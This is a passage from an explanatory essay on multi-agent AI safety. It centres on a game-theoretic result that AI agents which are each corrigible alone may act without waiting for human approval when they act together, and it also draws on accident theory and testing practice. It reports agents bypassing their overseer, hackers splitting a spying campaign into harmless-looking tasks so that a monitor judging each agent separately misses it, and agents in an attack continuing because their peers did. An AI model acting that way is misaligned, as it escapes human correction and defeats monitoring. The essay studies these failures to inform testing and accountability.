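A result about human oversight gives the structural argument some of its strongest support. An AI agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent can have good reason to be corrigible when it is unsure what a person wants. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examined whether this still holds for several such agents together.

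They begin with one agent, which is considering an action of unknown value u. It can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The human knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

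Suppose the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that waiting is best exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. Outside these limits, the agent is so confident that it expects to lose more from the human's mistakes than to gain from the human's knowledge.

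In the main example, agents A and B each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's value. If both run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and each knows what the other believes. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off.

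The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with A's estimate first.

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, A expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 if it launched its campaign without asking. Once A does so, B expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so B acts too. Neither can then do better by going back to waiting while the other still acts. Both acting is the only equilibrium in which the agents don't choose at random, and both expect much less from it than they would if both waited.

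A acts because of what its campaign adds when B's is already running. If A waits, the manager may run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. The amount that A's campaign adds is

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

A estimates that z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The rule for a single agent applies to z, so A would wait only if the mean were at most half the variance, or 0.16. For B the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36, so neither agent would wait.

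If the campaigns had separate budgets, their values would add up, and A's campaign would contribute u₁ whatever B did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in such cases any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together. But even a small departure from this sum can break the result. Suppose taking both actions brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action then expects to contribute 0.55 if the other agent acts, and no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues also report the same kind of failure with many other ways of combining the values.

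### How far the result supports the structural argument

The advertising agents are partly at fault. Each knows that the other holds the opposite opinion about both campaigns, and neither changes its mind. Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior beliefs and reason correctly cannot have common knowledge that they disagree in this way. So the agents must have started with different beliefs, each favouring its own project. If they settled on an average value of 0 for both campaigns and remained equally uncertain, both would wait. The example with the bonus, however, works even when the agents agree about everything.

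A single agent can also be reluctant to wait. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines a related setting with one agent, which shares a person's goal without knowing exactly what it is. It finds that small changes, such as repeating the game, making the human less than rational or attaching a penalty to feedback, can remove the agent's reason to defer. In the advertising example, both acting remains an equilibrium whenever each agent's optimism about its own campaign, and its pessimism about the other's, exceeds 0.3. Agents well inside the limit can therefore still fail together, so the failure doesn't depend on 0.48 being so close to 0.5.

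The definition of group failure is also strict. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two national AI systems that detect a cyber threat. Each earns 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, it earns 4 and the other earns 2. They call the pair collectively incorrigible because both acting is an equilibrium, even though both waiting is one too. The game is a stag hunt in which the better outcome is also the less risky one, since waiting has the higher expected payoff whenever the other system is more than one-third likely to wait.

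Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents move at the same time, can't communicate and don't revise their beliefs. They suggest that an agent that moved first might be able to signal that it was willing to wait. Their result also depends on the human making mistakes. If the human always chose the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already studied two agents that could always ask a human for supervision, and there too the outcome depends on what an agent believes about the human's rationality.

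This is all theory, and nobody has shown how often deployed agents reason this way. The theory establishes that a developer can't certify a group as corrigible by checking its members one at a time, but improving the members may still help.

### Replacing the agents, then the rules

We can test whether a conflict comes from the rules or the agents by asking whether changing only one of them would prevent it. For the advertising campaigns, either change would be enough. The same agents would wait if they had separate budgets, and agents with a common estimate would wait even with a shared budget.

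This is why shares of blame need not add up to 100%. Suppose a team of agents succeeds at the following rates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agents** | 40% | 85% |
| **New agents** | 80% | 90% |

Changing both the agents and the rules gains 50 percentage points. Changing only the agents gains 40, and changing only the rules gains 45. These gains overlap because each change prevents many of the same failures, so the old agents can seem responsible for 80% of the problem and the old rules for 90%.

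Conversely, if new agents alone raised success only to 42% and new rules alone only to 45%, each would seem to account for very little, even though together they still gained 50 points. This can happen when each change depends on the other, as when the new rules provide a shared notice board and the new agents read it carefully.

Averaging over the order of the changes is one way to make the shares add up. Shapley introduced this method in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. In the table, new agents add 40 points if they come first and 5 if they come second, an average of 22.5. New rules add 45 if they come first and 10 if they come second, an average of 27.5. But these averages alone don't determine which change to make first. If retraining a model costs millions and a new rule takes an afternoon to write, the rule should come first even if its share were smaller.

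With language models, it can be hard to say whether an experimenter has changed the game or the agents. A lock that prevents early orders changes the game because it removes an option. An instruction not to order early leaves the option open and changes only how the agent is likely to behave. But if every agent knows that the others received the same instruction, it also gives them a shared expectation, much as a convention does.

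The usual comparison with a coordinator is a less precise test, because a coordinator and a team differ in more than the information they have. The gap in performance between them combines all three losses described earlier, and a coordinator can itself do worse than pooled information would allow, as it did with the shared budget.

An experimenter could separate these effects by adding a team in which every agent receives everyone's information but still decides alone. Comparing this team with an ordinary one would show how much these agents gain from sharing information, and comparing it with the coordinator would show how much they lose by deciding separately.

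### An older dispute about accidents

Researchers who study industrial accidents have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and tightly coupled if one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that such systems would eventually have serious accidents however well people ran them.

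Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each adds new interactions. The AWS outage fits this, since the extra Enactors were a safety measure. He saw a dilemma in how to organise such a system. Because it is complex, people on the spot need to be able to use their own judgement, but because it is tightly coupled, it also needs central control and fixed procedures.

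Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who studied organisations with unusually good safety records, were more hopeful. Their 1987 article on American aircraft carriers describes crews that trained constantly, checked one another's work and let whoever knew most about a problem make the decision. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop flight operations. That right is a rule, although this school is sometimes said to put its faith in better people. The rule works partly because an unnecessary stop does little harm. If stopping did serious harm, giving everyone that power would create a unilateralist's curse.

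In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, but he found so many close calls that he judged Perrow's theory the better guide. Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow predicted accidents without saying how often they would occur, so a good safety record can't decisively disprove his theory, and Hopkins complained in 1999 that nobody had a clear way to measure complexity or coupling. The optimists mostly studied organisations that were already successful, so their studies can't show whether others with the same habits failed.

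Nancy Leveson, who also analysed the shootdown over Iraq, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, so a system can be unsafe even when each part is reliable. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, whose landing legs and software both behaved as their designers expected. Investigators thought the legs had most likely given off a false signal as they unfolded, which caused the software to register a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

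Leveson would ask which limits on behaviour the system needed and why nobody enforced them. For instance, the lander's software should have ignored touchdown signals while the lander was still high above the ground. With this method, an investigator doesn't have to choose between blaming the game and blaming the agents, because a missing limit may belong in an agent, a procedure or the connection between two parts. But the method is still subject to hindsight, because after any accident an investigator can name some limit that would have prevented it.

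### Testing agents alone and together

Some faults show up in tests of a single agent. A developer can check whether a model reports work it hasn't done, invents facts or overwrites a file without asking. The partners in such a test can be simple scripts, like the scouts in Anthropic's experiment on lying.

Agrawal and colleagues' result indicates when testing each agent's willingness to wait is enough to assess the group. It is enough if each agent's action adds the same amount whatever the others do. If the actions share a budget, a server or a deadline, the tester must find out what each agent does when it expects the others to go ahead.

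Anderson points out that a single-agent test can't show how a larger group would develop or what it could do. In August 2026 he found hardly any multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards. Apart from Vending Bench Arena, he mentions only some basic tests in the Claude Opus 5 system card. He also describes a hacking group that divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. The hackers meant harm, unlike the agents considered here, but the case shows what can go wrong when a monitor judges each agent's work separately.

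Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in the form people will use, starting with few agents and limited powers. Testers should also deliberately introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a late reply or two tools that give contradictory answers, and see whether the system contains the damage or spreads it. Deliberately delaying one program would have been a good test of the AWS Enactors.

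Such tests require many runs. Ten models can form 55 pairs and 715 groups of four, counting those that contain more than one copy of a model. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs, it takes about 3,000 runs of a single group to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Agents also adapt to one another, so a result may not hold for long after deployment.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

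### Who can make the change

If the structural argument is right about a particular failure, whoever could have changed the structure is responsible for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should often bear its cost, even if another party acted last or was more to blame.

A model's developer is best placed to correct habits that every copy shares, such as breaking promises or assuming that an unexplained obstacle is an attack. But a habit that helps in one setting may do harm in another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so. But training them to resist other agents'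 influence may make them hold to their own goals so firmly that people find them harder to correct.

The organisation that deploys the agents decides how many to run, what each can see and what each may change. When one organisation controls them all, it can give each its own directory, add a lock, name a primary agent or settle which user's request comes first. A developer can't do this in advance because it doesn't know which agents will meet.

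No single organisation can do this when agents belong to several of them. Reid and colleagues compare the situation to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national regulators follow a common international framework. A marketplace or other shared platform can provide such a framework for agents by defining the terms in their messages, confirming their identities and limiting how often they may act.

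The open internet may have no such platform. An agent that breaks an agreement there can return under another name, so a bad reputation means little. Websites once had similar trouble proving their identity, which the free certificate service Let's Encrypt did much to solve. Reid and colleagues say no widely trusted body does the same for agents, and suggest that a government-funded standards organisation may be the best candidate.

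They also advise organisations to decide before deployment whether a system's owner or whoever approves its actions will answer for it. Accountability then doesn't depend on finding one agent at fault afterwards.
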